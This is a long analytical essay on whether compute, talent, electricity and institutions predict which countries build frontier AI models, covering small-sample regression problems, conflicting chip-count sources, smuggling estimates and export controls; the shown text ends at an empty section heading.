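Talent splits the countries into the same two groups. Every country with at least 3,000 researchers succeeds and every other country fails, so talent gives exactly the same percentages at each slope, and the data give no reason to prefer either predictor.

*Global drivers of artificial intelligence development* (Ojeda-Castro, Ojeda-Millán and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores of 62 countries on all seven dimensions of the Global AI Index. The United States and China rank first and second on research, development and commercial ventures, so a threshold on any one of these dimensions can separate them from the other 60 countries. On research, China scores 71 and the next country, Switzerland, scores 38. Any threshold between 38 and 71 fits equally well, so we can't tell from the scores how much research is enough.

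Statisticians can still get a finite slope by penalising large coefficients, as in a method David Firth proposed in 1993, but the slope's size then depends largely on the penalty.

### The pull of the United States and China

In an ordinary regression, the two leaders cause a different problem because their scores are so far from everyone else's. On commercial ventures, the United States scores 100, China 44 and the median country about 3. Removing the United States and China eliminates 88 per cent of the variation in that dimension.

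Across all 62 countries, each additional point on research is associated with 0.68 more points on commercial ventures, and the correlation is 0.85. Without the United States and China, the slope falls to 0.30 and the correlation to 0.70. A line fitted to the other 60 countries would predict a commercial score of 29 for the United States and 21 for China, far below their actual scores.

Dropping the two leading countries also reduces the variance inflation factor from 3.5 to 1.9, but it leaves less information for separating research from commercial ventures. These countries supply much of the variation in research, and without them the part of research that commercial ventures do not predict is about a fifth smaller.

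Neither slope is clearly right. One mostly reflects the gap between the two leading countries and everyone else, and the other leaves out the only countries that have succeeded. Taking logarithms would reduce the leaders' influence on the slope, but it assumes that proportional differences matter more than absolute ones, and there is too little data to test that.

Ojeda-Castro and colleagues used these scores to estimate how national conditions affect each other. They combined research and development into "innovation", and commercial ventures and government strategy into "investment". The standardised coefficients were 0.64 from talent to innovation, 0.31 from infrastructure to innovation and 0.86 from innovation to investment. They interpret these as effects and advise governments to put money into skills and infrastructure. But innovation is the only predictor of investment in their model,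 so the 0.86 is a correlation, and a model in which investment affects innovation would fit about as well. They report no results without the United States and China.

### A productivity study with 20 countries

A single country can make a large difference in a smaller sample. Shin and Kang (2026), in *Forecasting AI-Era Productivity*, studied why firms' use of AI is associated with faster productivity growth in some countries than in others. Their outcome is growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, so it does not measure who builds AI.

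Across 20 rich countries, the share of firms using AI accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in productivity growth. Without South Korea, it accounted for 51 per cent. South Korea had high adoption, at 28 per cent of firms, but its productivity grew only 0.48 per cent a year. Denmark had the same adoption rate, and its productivity grew 1.82 per cent a year.

Shin and Kang attribute the difference to "convergence capacity", roughly people's ability to judge what AI produces and combine it with their own understanding. They scored each country from 1 to 3, using school test results, university enrolment across disciplines and research collaboration. They then added the score to the equation, along with an interaction term (the score multiplied by the adoption rate) that lets the effect of adoption vary with the score. The new equation accounted for 86 per cent of the variation.

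Shin and Kang's theory depends on the interaction, and the evidence for it is weak. They randomly resampled the original 20 countries to estimate its uncertainty, and the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.001 to 0.057, which just includes zero. They attribute this to the small sample and note that a one-sided test for a positive effect gives a p-value of 0.029. That is a reasonable defence if the theory predicted the direction in advance. They also cite a very large effect size, but they calculated it from the fit of the whole equation, not from the interaction.

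Most of the improvement comes from the score. In the paper's printed data, with the scores coded as it describes, adoption and the score account for about 82 per cent of the variation without the interaction. Adding the interaction raises this to about 84 per cent, slightly below the published figure. Only two countries, Italy and South Korea, have the lowest score, so the estimate of how adoption works in low-scoring countries depends on those two.

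The score has some predictive value. Shin and Kang left out each country in turn and predicted its growth from the rest. The full equation missed by 0.17 percentage points on average, compared with 0.41 for adoption alone. But the theory was developed to explain South Korea's slow growth, so its success there is weak support for it.

### Countries that share companies, chips and models

Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden all have Shin and Kang's top score and had productivity growth between 1.4 and 2.1 per cent. They are neighbours with similar institutions and closely linked economies, so they provide less evidence than four independent countries would. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who in the 1880s questioned whether societies that had borrowed customs from each other should count as independent cases.

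Ordinary standard errors assume that one country's miss is unrelated to another's, which is doubtful for AI. Countries under the same American export rules gain or lose access to chips together. Suppose that 36 countries form nine groups of four, and that the misses of countries in the same group have a correlation of 0.5. For a predictor that is identical within each group, such as a country's standing under export rules, the variance of the coefficient rises by this factor:

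1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5

The 36 countries then provide only as much information as about 14 independent countries. A predictor that varies freely within the groups loses much less information. Researchers can correct standard errors for grouping, but the usual corrections are unreliable with as few as nine groups.

Stanford HAI reports that almost all the computing power behind notable models comes from a single chip foundry in Taiwan. A disruption there could slow developers in every country at once. In a comparison of countries in the same year, the intercept would absorb a setback that hit them all equally, but not one that did more harm to countries with few stored chips.

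Sharing also breaks the link between a country's result and its own resources. A developer in a country with little compute can adapt a Chinese open-weight model and benefit from the chips and researchers that went into it. If the adapted model scores well, a regression would count this as a success for that country and underestimate how much compute matters. Similarly, if Google DeepMind's models count as British, the regression would match them with Britain's chips, although DeepMind's American parent company can supply computing power from elsewhere. A researcher who moves abroad changes the figures for two countries at once, lowering one and raising the other.

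### Adding more years

Researchers can get more data by following the same countries over time, in what economists call a panel. Stanford HAI's tool ranks 36 countries for each year from 2017 to 2023, which makes 252 observations instead of 36.

These are not 252 independent cases, because countries change slowly. For a predictor that hardly changes from year to year, the useful number of observations over seven years is approximately:

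252 / (1 + 6 × correlation between a country's misses in different years)

| Correlation between a country's misses in different years | Equivalent number of independent observations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 252 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.9 | 39 |
| 1 | 36 |

Countries' positions in AI change slowly, so the true figure is probably near the bottom of the table. The United States has led Stanford's ranking every year since 2018, according to Fattorini and colleagues. Predictors such as population and the quality of government also change little in seven years. If the correlation is 0.9, seven years of data add about as much information as three extra countries would.

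Pooling the years can also create a false result. Almost everywhere, companies have installed more chips each year and models have improved. A regression that ignored the year would show capability rising with chips, even if countries with more chips had no advantage. Analysts can avoid this by comparing countries only within the same year, but that leaves them with 36 countries whose positions barely change.

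Researchers can instead compare each country only with its own past. This removes lasting differences between countries, such as size or geography, which would otherwise be hard to control for. But a country whose outcome never changes provides no information. Epoch AI credits every frontier model since 2023 to the United States, so if the outcome is having built one, no country's status has changed in that time and the regression can't estimate any effects. Measuring how many months each country lags behind the frontier is better, since China's lag has ranged from four to 14 months, though some of that variation is measurement error.

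Missing data, like changes of method between editions, can distort comparisons between years. If an indicator is missing for every country in some year, Fattorini and colleagues' tool leaves it out and gives its weight to the other indicators.

The main advantage of panel data over a single year of data is that it shows the order of events. If a country acquired chips well before its developers began to catch up, their success probably didn't attract the chips. But only countries that catch up or fall behind provide this kind of evidence, and seven years of data on 36 countries include very few of them.

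## Does compute predict which countries reach the frontier?

Compute should be the national predictor most likely to hold up with so few cases, because the argument for it doesn't rest on comparing countries. It is still hard to test, partly because analysts disagree about how much compute each country has.

### Why more chips should give better models

Developers can use extra compute to improve their models in two main ways. They can train at a larger scale, with more parameters, data or practice on hard problems, and they can run more experiments to find out which designs work before paying for an expensive training run. Each further step in quality tends to require multiplying the compute, so the ratio between two countries' compute is more informative than the difference.

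When compute runs short, developers limit how much customers can use their models, raise prices, cut research or train smaller models, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). CNAS argues that chip production became the tightest constraint on American companies in 2026, after two years in which electricity was more often the problem.

Frontier AI development happens inside companies, but a national compute total combines the chips of many firms, including those that Google and Meta use to choose advertisements. At the end of 2025, the American developer xAI had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents, and Google owned about 5 million. A country with a million H100-equivalents spread among ten rival developers might be worse placed to reach the frontier than one with half as many in a single company.

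### Counting a country's chips

The oldest source is the TOP500, which ranks the fastest supercomputers by how quickly they solve linear equations and includes only machines whose owners choose to submit them. In *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025) found that countries with more capacity on the list since 1995 published more breakthrough papers combining AI and supercomputing between 2017 and 2024. They counted a paper as a breakthrough if it was among the most-cited 1 per cent and introduced a term that later papers reused.

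The comparison between countries' computing power and their breakthrough papers is weak evidence about frontier models. Both measures are national totals, so big countries tend to score high on both. The comparison also leaves out countries without a breakthrough paper, and so drops the cases where computing power led to no success. Bianchini and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish causation. The list of computing systems misses most of the commercial clusters that companies use to train AI models.

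Epoch AI's cluster data aim to fill that gap by recording known AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes about 75 per cent of their total performance to the United States and 15 per cent to China, about the same shares that Negele and Abecassis used. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* has figures for July 2025 that imply shares of 69 and 18 per cent. It estimates that the data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity and treats the Chinese figure as a lower bound. With so little coverage, a few sites can change a country's total. The recorded US total rose by 24 per cent in July 2025 alone.

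Epoch's newer database of large data centres covers more. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026), it included more than 60 sites in July 2026, accounting for about 27 per cent of deployed compute, and three of the top 60 sites were Chinese.

Customs records cover more chips because Taiwan packages almost all advanced AI chips, so most of them cross a border. Combining these records with Chinese production shows that 72 per cent of the compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number. China's share of chips is nearly double its share of compute because Chinese companies rely more on weaker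 chips.

Raw trade statistics would give very different results. The Federal Reserve added up imports under three customs codes that cover servers, processors and parts. On that measure the United States took 49 per cent of world imports in July 2025 and China and Hong Kong took 19 per cent, though in March China and Hong Kong had imported slightly more than the United States. These totals include products unrelated to AI and parts that a country imports only to assemble and export again.

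Customs officers also classify the same goods differently. In July 2025, the American and Taiwanese totals for Taiwan's shipments to the United States were within 3 per cent of each other, but American officials put 69 per cent of the trade under the code for processing units and Taiwanese officials put 29 per cent there. An analyst who relied on that code alone could get a figure 2.3 times as high from the American records as from the Taiwanese ones.

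A fourth approach measures who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' combined share at just over 5 per cent, less than that of any one of the top American owners.

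| Measure | United States (%) | China (%) | American compute as a multiple of Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and parts imported, July 2025 | 49 | 19 | 2.6 |
| Known AI clusters, July 2025 | 69 | 18 | 4 |
| Known AI clusters, April 2025 | 75 | 15 | 5 |
| Where chips ended up, since 2022 | 72 | 10 | 7 |
| Who owned them, end of 2025 | 71 (five firms only) | 5 | 13 or more |

The United States ranks first in all five rows, but the size of its lead varies fivefold. Forecasts that use announced projects have another source of error. In the Federal Reserve's figures, countries outside the United States, the EU and China had 14 per cent as much cluster capacity as the United States in July 2025. Their plans would bring them to 79 per cent by 2030, but two-thirds of that planned capacity appears only in the final year, where the Federal Reserve also put some undated projects.

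### Location, ownership and use

If a Singaporean cloud company puts American chips in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to a Chinese developer, the chips count towards Malaysia's total by location, Singapore's by ownership, and China's by use. Only use bears directly on who can train a model, and it is the hardest of the three to observe.

Such arrangements are common enough to matter. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services are helping Chinese models spread. Epoch's ownership figures leave out any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explained in May that American export law did not regulate remote access to chips. The American rule of November 2026 now covers large rentals to Chinese companies, so China could lose some of its usable compute even if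 no chips move.

Owning compute is a poor guide to which developers reach the frontier, even within the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer*. Microsoft and Amazon own far more than either and rent much of it to competing developers, but Epoch AI judges their in-house labs to be well behind those of Google and Meta.

Location and ownership also differ widely in other parts of the industry. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements. Nine are linked to Swiss companies, but only one is linked to operations in Switzerland. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one element linked to its companies and four to its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link proves that a government controls the activity.

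One way to measure a country's compute use is to add up the compute that went into its published models. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* does this with Epoch's list of notable models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the compute. But a country appears in the data only if it has released a notable model, so using this measure to predict which countries will reach the frontier is circular.

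### Smuggled chips

China's total is also uncertain because traders have smuggled in chips since the United States restricted exports in 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000.

Epoch AI estimated that figure in two ways. It first added up alleged cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. It then estimated the size of the Chinese black market from the number of sellers and their typical volumes, which gave a median of about 700,000.

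The assumed detection rate affects the estimated total most. If the confirmed part of the allegations came to 130,000, the true total would be 520,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, 1.3 million at 10 per cent, and about 160,000 at 80 per cent. Epoch AI considers all three rates possible.

Two cases, one involving the server maker Supermicro and the other the cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged diversions. The two estimates may also overlap, because some of the chips on sale in China may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. Averaging the estimates narrows the range, probably too much if both depend on the same chips.

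Trade records offer a rough check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the price implied by the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone.

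Epoch AI estimates that the alleged smuggling cases amount to about a quarter of the compute China acquired legally or made itself, which implies that this legal and domestic stock is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The median estimate of smuggling is about 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a world total of roughly 22 million.

| Smuggled chips (H100-equivalents) | China's total | Smuggled share of total | China's share of the world | Five American firms' compute as a multiple of China's |
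|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 0% | 5% | 13 |
| 290,000 (low estimate) | 1.5 million | 19% | 7% | 10 |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.9 million | 35% | 8% | 8 |
| 1.6 million (high estimate) | 2.8 million | 57% | 13% | 6 |

The top of Epoch's range for China's total is 88 per cent higher than the bottom, a large margin of error for the most important data point after the United States. Even the lowest estimate is about five times the 231,000 that Abecassis and colleagues counted for October 2025, probably because their count relied on known clusters.

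Other estimates of chip smuggling can look further apart than they are because they use different units. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites a figure of over 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025. Epoch's median estimate is 466,000 chips, or about 660,000 H100-equivalents, because many of the chips were newer, more powerful models.

### A short lag on a small share

Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, put the U.S. lead over China at six to nine months and U.S. compute at about seven times China's. Whether we should expect that lag from a sevenfold gap depends on how fast compute requirements change.

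Suppose that capability depends only on compute, that both countries' compute grows at the same rate, and that better methods reduce the compute needed for any given capability. China then reaches an American result once its own growth and the falling requirement have made up the gap:

lag in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(G × E)

R is American compute divided by Chinese compute, G is the factor by which each country's compute grows in a year, E is the factor by which the requirement falls in a year, and ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows the predicted lag in months. It uses 2.5 for G because Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

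| American compute as a multiple of Chinese | Requirement stays the same | Requirement falls threefold a year | Requirement falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (known clusters) | 18 | 8 | 5 |
| 7 (where chips ended up) | 25 | 12 | 7 |
| 13 (ownership) | 34 | 15 | 10 |

The observed average of seven months fits a compute-only account if the compute requirement falls about tenfold a year. If it falls threefold, China is doing much better than expected from its chips, except on the cluster measure. The choice of measure affects the prediction almost as much as the disagreement about methods, and the model is too simple to settle either question.

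### DeepSeek and South Korea

In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the leading American model in a ranking based on people's votes, and many commentators took this as proof that chips no longer mattered much. DeepSeek had reported training V3, the model R1 was built on, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. That is about 2,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 0.2 per cent of what Chinese companies legally held a year later.

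The small number covers one training run and excludes the experiments that came before it. We can therefore infer little from it about how much compute DeepSeek needed in total, and even less about whether a country with 2,000 chips could have done the same. The timing was also unusual. Reasoning models were only a few months old, and developers had not yet spent heavily on scaling up the technique, so a modest run could compete.

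In the Federal Reserve's figures, China's recorded cluster capacity grew more than sixfold during 2024, while American capacity grew less than fourfold. By the time DeepSeek released R1, the recorded gap had narrowed to 2.6 times, as one would expect if compute mattered. DeepSeek's later models trailed the frontier by five to eight months on Microsoft's and CAISI's measures, though those tests differed from the one on which R1 had drawn level.

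South Korea is a harder case for compute as a predictor. On Stanford's first count for 2025, it had a tenth as many notable models as the United States and a sixth as many as China. To produce that many models, it would need about 7 per cent of the world's compute at the American ratio of models to compute, or less than 2 per cent at the Chinese ratio. The higher figure is implausible because South Korea would then have about two-fifths of all compute outside the United States and China, a total that includes Japan, the whole of Europe and the Gulf states.

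If South Korea had 2 per cent of compute, or one thirty-sixth of the American share, the formula would predict a lag of 13 months, even with the compute requirement falling tenfold a year. Microsoft measured a lag of 5.9 months in 2025, though this was based on a single LG model, and by August 2026 Korean developers were well behind the best Chinese one. Compute may still have mattered, but it can't explain why South Korea came so close to the frontier in 2025.

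The South Korean government has promised its three chosen teams 1,000 B200 chips, equivalent to about 2,500 H100s, or 0.2 per cent of China's legal and domestic stock.

### Two explanations for the short lag

On one view, compute still explains most of the gap between countries, and Chinese executives seem to agree. Feith notes in testimony to Congress that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips the main constraint on their ambitions. They have reasons to blame chips for their products' shortcomings, but such admissions are also embarrassing for companies that must attract customers and investors.

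Others stress how much Chinese developers achieve with the chips they have. Chan, also testifying to Congress, described designs that activate only part of a model for each piece of text, a DeepSeek method that reduces the compute needed to process long passages, and a Moonshot design that handles up to a million units of text with far less compute. Companies can use the chips they save on serving users for research.

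Better methods shorten the lag only if the leaders don't adopt them too. DeepSeek published its method, and Z.ai has already adopted it. American developers can do the same and apply it to many more chips, so published efficiency gains should lower costs everywhere and leave the ranking largely unchanged.

Distillation helps only countries that are behind, by letting them benefit from compute that someone else paid for. Fedasiuk (2026) makes this complaint in the title of *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. If the complaint is right, compute could predict which countries lead but be a poor predictor of which ones follow closely. A country with few chips could stay a few months behind for years, with little prospect of moving ahead.

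The recent crackdown on distillation is a poor test of the second explanation because Washington has tightened chip controls at the same time. If Chinese models fall further behind after losing access to American outputs, either explanation could account for it.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of the year, yet in July Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within weeks of the frontier on one index. Compute could still be a useful predictor, since chips take time to install and models take months to train, so the effect of those purchases may appear later. But forecasters should state the expected delay in advance, because a delay chosen after the fact could explain almost any result.

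### Success buys chips

Compute can also be a result of success. Developers with leading models earn more and raise capital more easily, and they spend much of the money on chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026, according to CNAS. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Wang adds that revenue and plentiful compute draw researchers to the United States, including many from China, so success increases both compute and talent, two of the predictors.

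In the Federal Reserve's data, China had more recorded AI computing capacity than the United States from March to December 2021. A ranking on that measure at the time would have put China first, but American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. The American lead in computing capacity widened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By December 2023, recorded American capacity had more than tripled, while China's had risen by 19 per cent.

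The United States introduced its controls on advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and tightened them a year later. Investors' enthusiasm for American developers and the restrictions on Chinese ones could each have widened the gap, and data from two countries are not enough to separate their effects. A regression of this year's lag on this year's compute would attribute the whole gap to compute.

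Measuring compute a few years earlier would reduce the problem, but the 2021 figures would predict the wrong country. Epoch's early data may be too incomplete for the purpose, or the machines that mattered in 2021 may have been the ones one company was willing to devote to a single model.

### When governments control the predictor

Export controls make compute look less important than it is in country comparisons that don't account for them. The United States restricts chip exports to China because it considers China the country most able to use them, so the strongest challenger has less compute than it would otherwise buy. Reverse causation makes compute look more important than it is, and nobody knows which error is larger.

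Export controls can also change compute faster than any economic trend. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 with a total ban on chip exports to China and no smuggling. Approving exports of one Nvidia chip, the B30A, would cut that advantage to less than four times. If these gaps lasted until the two countries' total stocks differed by the same ratios, the formula used earlier would predict a lag of 13 months under the ban and five months with B30A exports, assuming that the compute requirement falls tenfold a year.

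Actual policy has moved back and forth. China had imported H20 chips worth nearly $18 billion, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the United States required a licence for them in April 2025. Washington lifted that restriction in July, and then China restricted imports. The United States later allowed sales of the more powerful H200, which would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). By March 2026 uncertainty over the rules had stalled those sales, and Nvidia moved the manufacturing capacity to newer chips for American customers. Because chips were scarce, this reduced China's compute and increased that of the United States.

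Chinese production is too small to make up the difference soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. China's compute will therefore depend largely on US export controls, smuggling and Chinese import rules. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group considers both a bargain with China and strict enforcement, and thinks a middle course more likely. Anyone who uses compute to forecast China's position must first forecast which of these policies will prevail.

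## Do talent, energy and institutions predict it?

Compute could not explain why South Korea came so close to the frontier in 2025. Forecasters usually turn next to talent, energy or institutions, which might also explain why some countries have so much more compute than others.

### Researchers in total and per person

Stanford HAI takes its talent figures from Zeki, a data company that identifies AI authors and inventors by the research, datasets and models they produce. The 2025 count was 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Switzerland ranked first relative to population, Singapore second and the United States eighth. The table also shows the lags Microsoft measured that year, with a dash for countries that have no model in the world's top 200.

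| Country | AI authors and inventors | Per 100,000 people | Months behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 65 | 0 |
| India | 50,460 | 3 | – |
| Germany | 48,520 | 58 | – |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 50 | 7.7 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 76 | 7.8 |
| France | 18,820 | 27 | 7.0 |
| Switzerland | 9,980 | 110 | – |
| Singapore | 6,610 | 110 | – |
| South Korea | 5,960 | 12 | 5.9 |
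| Israel | 5,190 | 52 | 11.6 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | 28 | – |

With so few successes, a simple check is to pair each successful country with each unsuccessful one and count how often the successful country scores higher. A useless predictor would get about half the pairs right. Of the 21 countries in Zeki's data, six have a model in Microsoft's top 200, which makes 90 pairs. The total number of researchers gets 62 pairs right (69 per cent), and the number per person gets 43 right (48 per cent). Totals do better than per-person figures, as expected if a developer needs a team of a certain size. But luck alone would give a result at least as far from half as 69 per cent about one time in five.

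South Korea and Israel account for most of the errors. Both have fewer researchers than Brazil or Spain by this count. The count may be wrong, since it also shows Japan with fewer than half as many as the Netherlands. It may miss people who work inside companies or publish little in English.

Zeki's data also leave out China, so a regression using them would exclude the second most successful country. Because Zeki identifies people partly by the models they build, a country's talent score rises when its developers succeed.

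Talent measures based on published papers increasingly reflect university research, so they are becoming a worse guide to who works on frontier models. According to Stanford HAI, companies contributed to 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those from 2024, while their share of notable models kept growing.

### Fewer people are moving to the United States

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 per cent since 2017, and 80 per cent in the last year. These figures imply that the number was still about 55 per cent of its 2017 level a year earlier, so roughly half of the fall happened in the last year. Some of that recent fall may disappear when the data are complete, if researchers take time to publish from a new address.

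Net migration of researchers to the United States is small compared with the number already there. The 12-month average of arrivals minus departures peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. If these are monthly numbers, the country gained about 300 researchers in 2025, or 0.1 per cent of the number already there. Even at the peak, the gain was under 2 per cent a year.

American developers still released more notable models in 2025 than those of any other country. But people who arrived years ago did most of the work on those models, so the fall in arrivals may do harm later. Arrivals are more useful for forecasts five or ten years ahead, and the sharpest part of the fall is too recent for anyone to have tested its effect.

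India's pattern is almost the opposite of that in the United States. Its net loss of researchers has shrunk so much that Stanford HAI describes the country as turning from an exporter of talent into an importer, although in 2025 it still lost more than any other country in the data.

### Where researchers train and where they work

A country can train many researchers but employ few of them. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) revisited a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. The table shows what percentage of these researchers took their first degree in each place and what percentage worked there.

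| Country or region | First degree | Place of work |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 59 |
| China | 29 | 11 |
| Europe | 17 | 10 |

A forecaster in 2019 would have put China level with Europe based on where authors worked, but ahead of everyone based on where they earned their first degrees. Place of work better predicted who would lead, while first degrees better predicted that China would pull away from Europe. By 2022, Chinese institutions employed 28 per cent of the conference's authors and American ones 42 per cent.

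More recent counts favour China, though they define a researcher differently. CFR reports that 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones. The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* reports that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that half of those presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 began their careers in China. But MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, using 2022 data, found that far more of the top 2 per cent or so of researchers worked in the United States than in any other country. The broadest counts put China first by a wide margin, yet every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States.

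Sheehan and Zhuang also traced the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had studied in China and then worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. That retention rate is high, given the visa restrictions and prosecutions of those years.

But averages can hide the people who matter most. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who left, founded Moonshot in 2023, and its Kimi K3 model came within weeks of the frontier in July 2026. A national talent statistic would have counted his return as one researcher out of thousands.

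### Who built DeepSeek's models

Among near-frontier developers, DeepSeek has the best-documented staff backgrounds. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart (Hoover Institution, 2026) looked up the careers of the 356 people who signed the company's seven main papers. They found affiliations for 271, of whom 145, or 53.5 per cent, had worked and studied only at Chinese institutions. Depending on the backgrounds of the other 85, the share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41 to 65 per cent.

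Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes further and describes DeepSeek's team as educated entirely in China. The Hoover data do not support that. Eighty of DeepSeek's authors had an American affiliation at some point, and they were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. China can clearly staff a developer mostly from its own universities, but time abroad was more common among the core researchers.

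The study also shows that a lab's success can raise its score on a talent measure. The median citation count of DeepSeek's authors rose from 249 to 681 in a year, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's papers.

The team's 356 authors equal about 12 per cent of the researchers that Zeki finds in the United Arab Emirates, the smallest total in its data. Nearly any rich country has enough AI researchers to fill a laboratory of that size, although few may have enough with experience of very large training runs. Getting them to work for one developer with enough chips is harder.

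### Talent after allowing for compute

Europe gives some idea of how much talent can do with little compute. The ten European countries in Zeki's data have about 165,000 AI authors and inventors, three-quarters of the American total. In 2025 Europe released two notable models and the United States released 50. The EU's share of AI clusters is about a fifteenth of the American share, so the gap in compute is much closer to the gap in notable models.

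Income accounts for much of the rest of the pattern. The countries with the most researchers per person are all rich. A country's total number of researchers reflects both its wealth and its population, so it has the same weakness as the article count in the French development agency's index.

Even after allowing for compute and income, talent helps to explain why developers with similar chips get different results. Meta's struggles despite its huge stock of chips, and Moonshot's success with far fewer, are consistent with this. But this evidence is about particular people in particular companies, which national headcounts do not capture.

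### Generating electricity and getting it to chips

Energy statistics rank countries very differently depending on what they cover. CFR reports that China generates twice as much electricity as the United States, so generation alone would predict that China leads in AI. Generation does identify the two leading countries, but the next three, India, Russia and Japan, had no models on Microsoft's list. National generation mostly reflects the size of an economy, because a large economy generates a lot of electricity whether or not it has an AI industry.

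Data-centre capacity is closer to what developers need. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) gives the International Energy Agency's estimates of 53.7 gigawatts for the United States and 31.9 for China, together about 86 per cent of the world total. Microsoft's report describes this as a share of global compute, but the figure, like BCG's measure, includes data centres that do other work, which exaggerates China's share.

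The number of data centres is an even worse measure. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. Dividing the capacity figures by these counts implies that the average Chinese site is about seven times as large as the average American one. The list probably misses many Chinese sites, and it counts a server room the same as a vast campus.

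### When power is the limit

A developer needs both chips and the power to run them, and extra supplies of one do not make up for a shortage of the other:

usable compute = the smaller of (chips owned) and (power available / power per chip)

Stanford HAI puts the world's AI chips at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. That is about 1.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a country with a million H100-equivalents and 1 gigawatt of available power could run only about 580,000 of them. Another 100,000 chips would not increase its usable computing power, but another 100 megawatts would let it run about 58,000 more of the chips it already has. With 3 gigawatts, it could run all its chips, and more power would not increase its computing power.

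The formula suggests that power limits the United States more than China, which is consistent with American companies having complained about electricity and Chinese companies about chips. China's stock of about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, the median estimate including smuggled chips, would need about 3.3 gigawatts, a tenth of the country's data-centre capacity. Chinese-made chips use more power for the same work, but even if the whole stock used three times as much, it would need less than a third of that capacity. If 72 per cent of the world's AI chips are in the United States, they need about 21 gigawatts, or 40 per cent of American data-centre capacity.

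Electricity supply hardly matters yet for smaller countries. The 1,000 B200 chips that South Korea's government promised its developers would need only about 4 megawatts. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found no major AI chip cluster known to be operating in South Korea. South Korean developers may have used smaller clusters or rented chips abroad, so the country's electricity supply can explain little of their success.

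A regression across many countries could find no effect of energy, because most of them have too few chips for electricity to be the limit. The same regression on the few countries with millions of chips might find a large effect. The limit also changes over time. In 2026, the main shortage for American companies shifted from electricity to chips.

### What a year's delay costs

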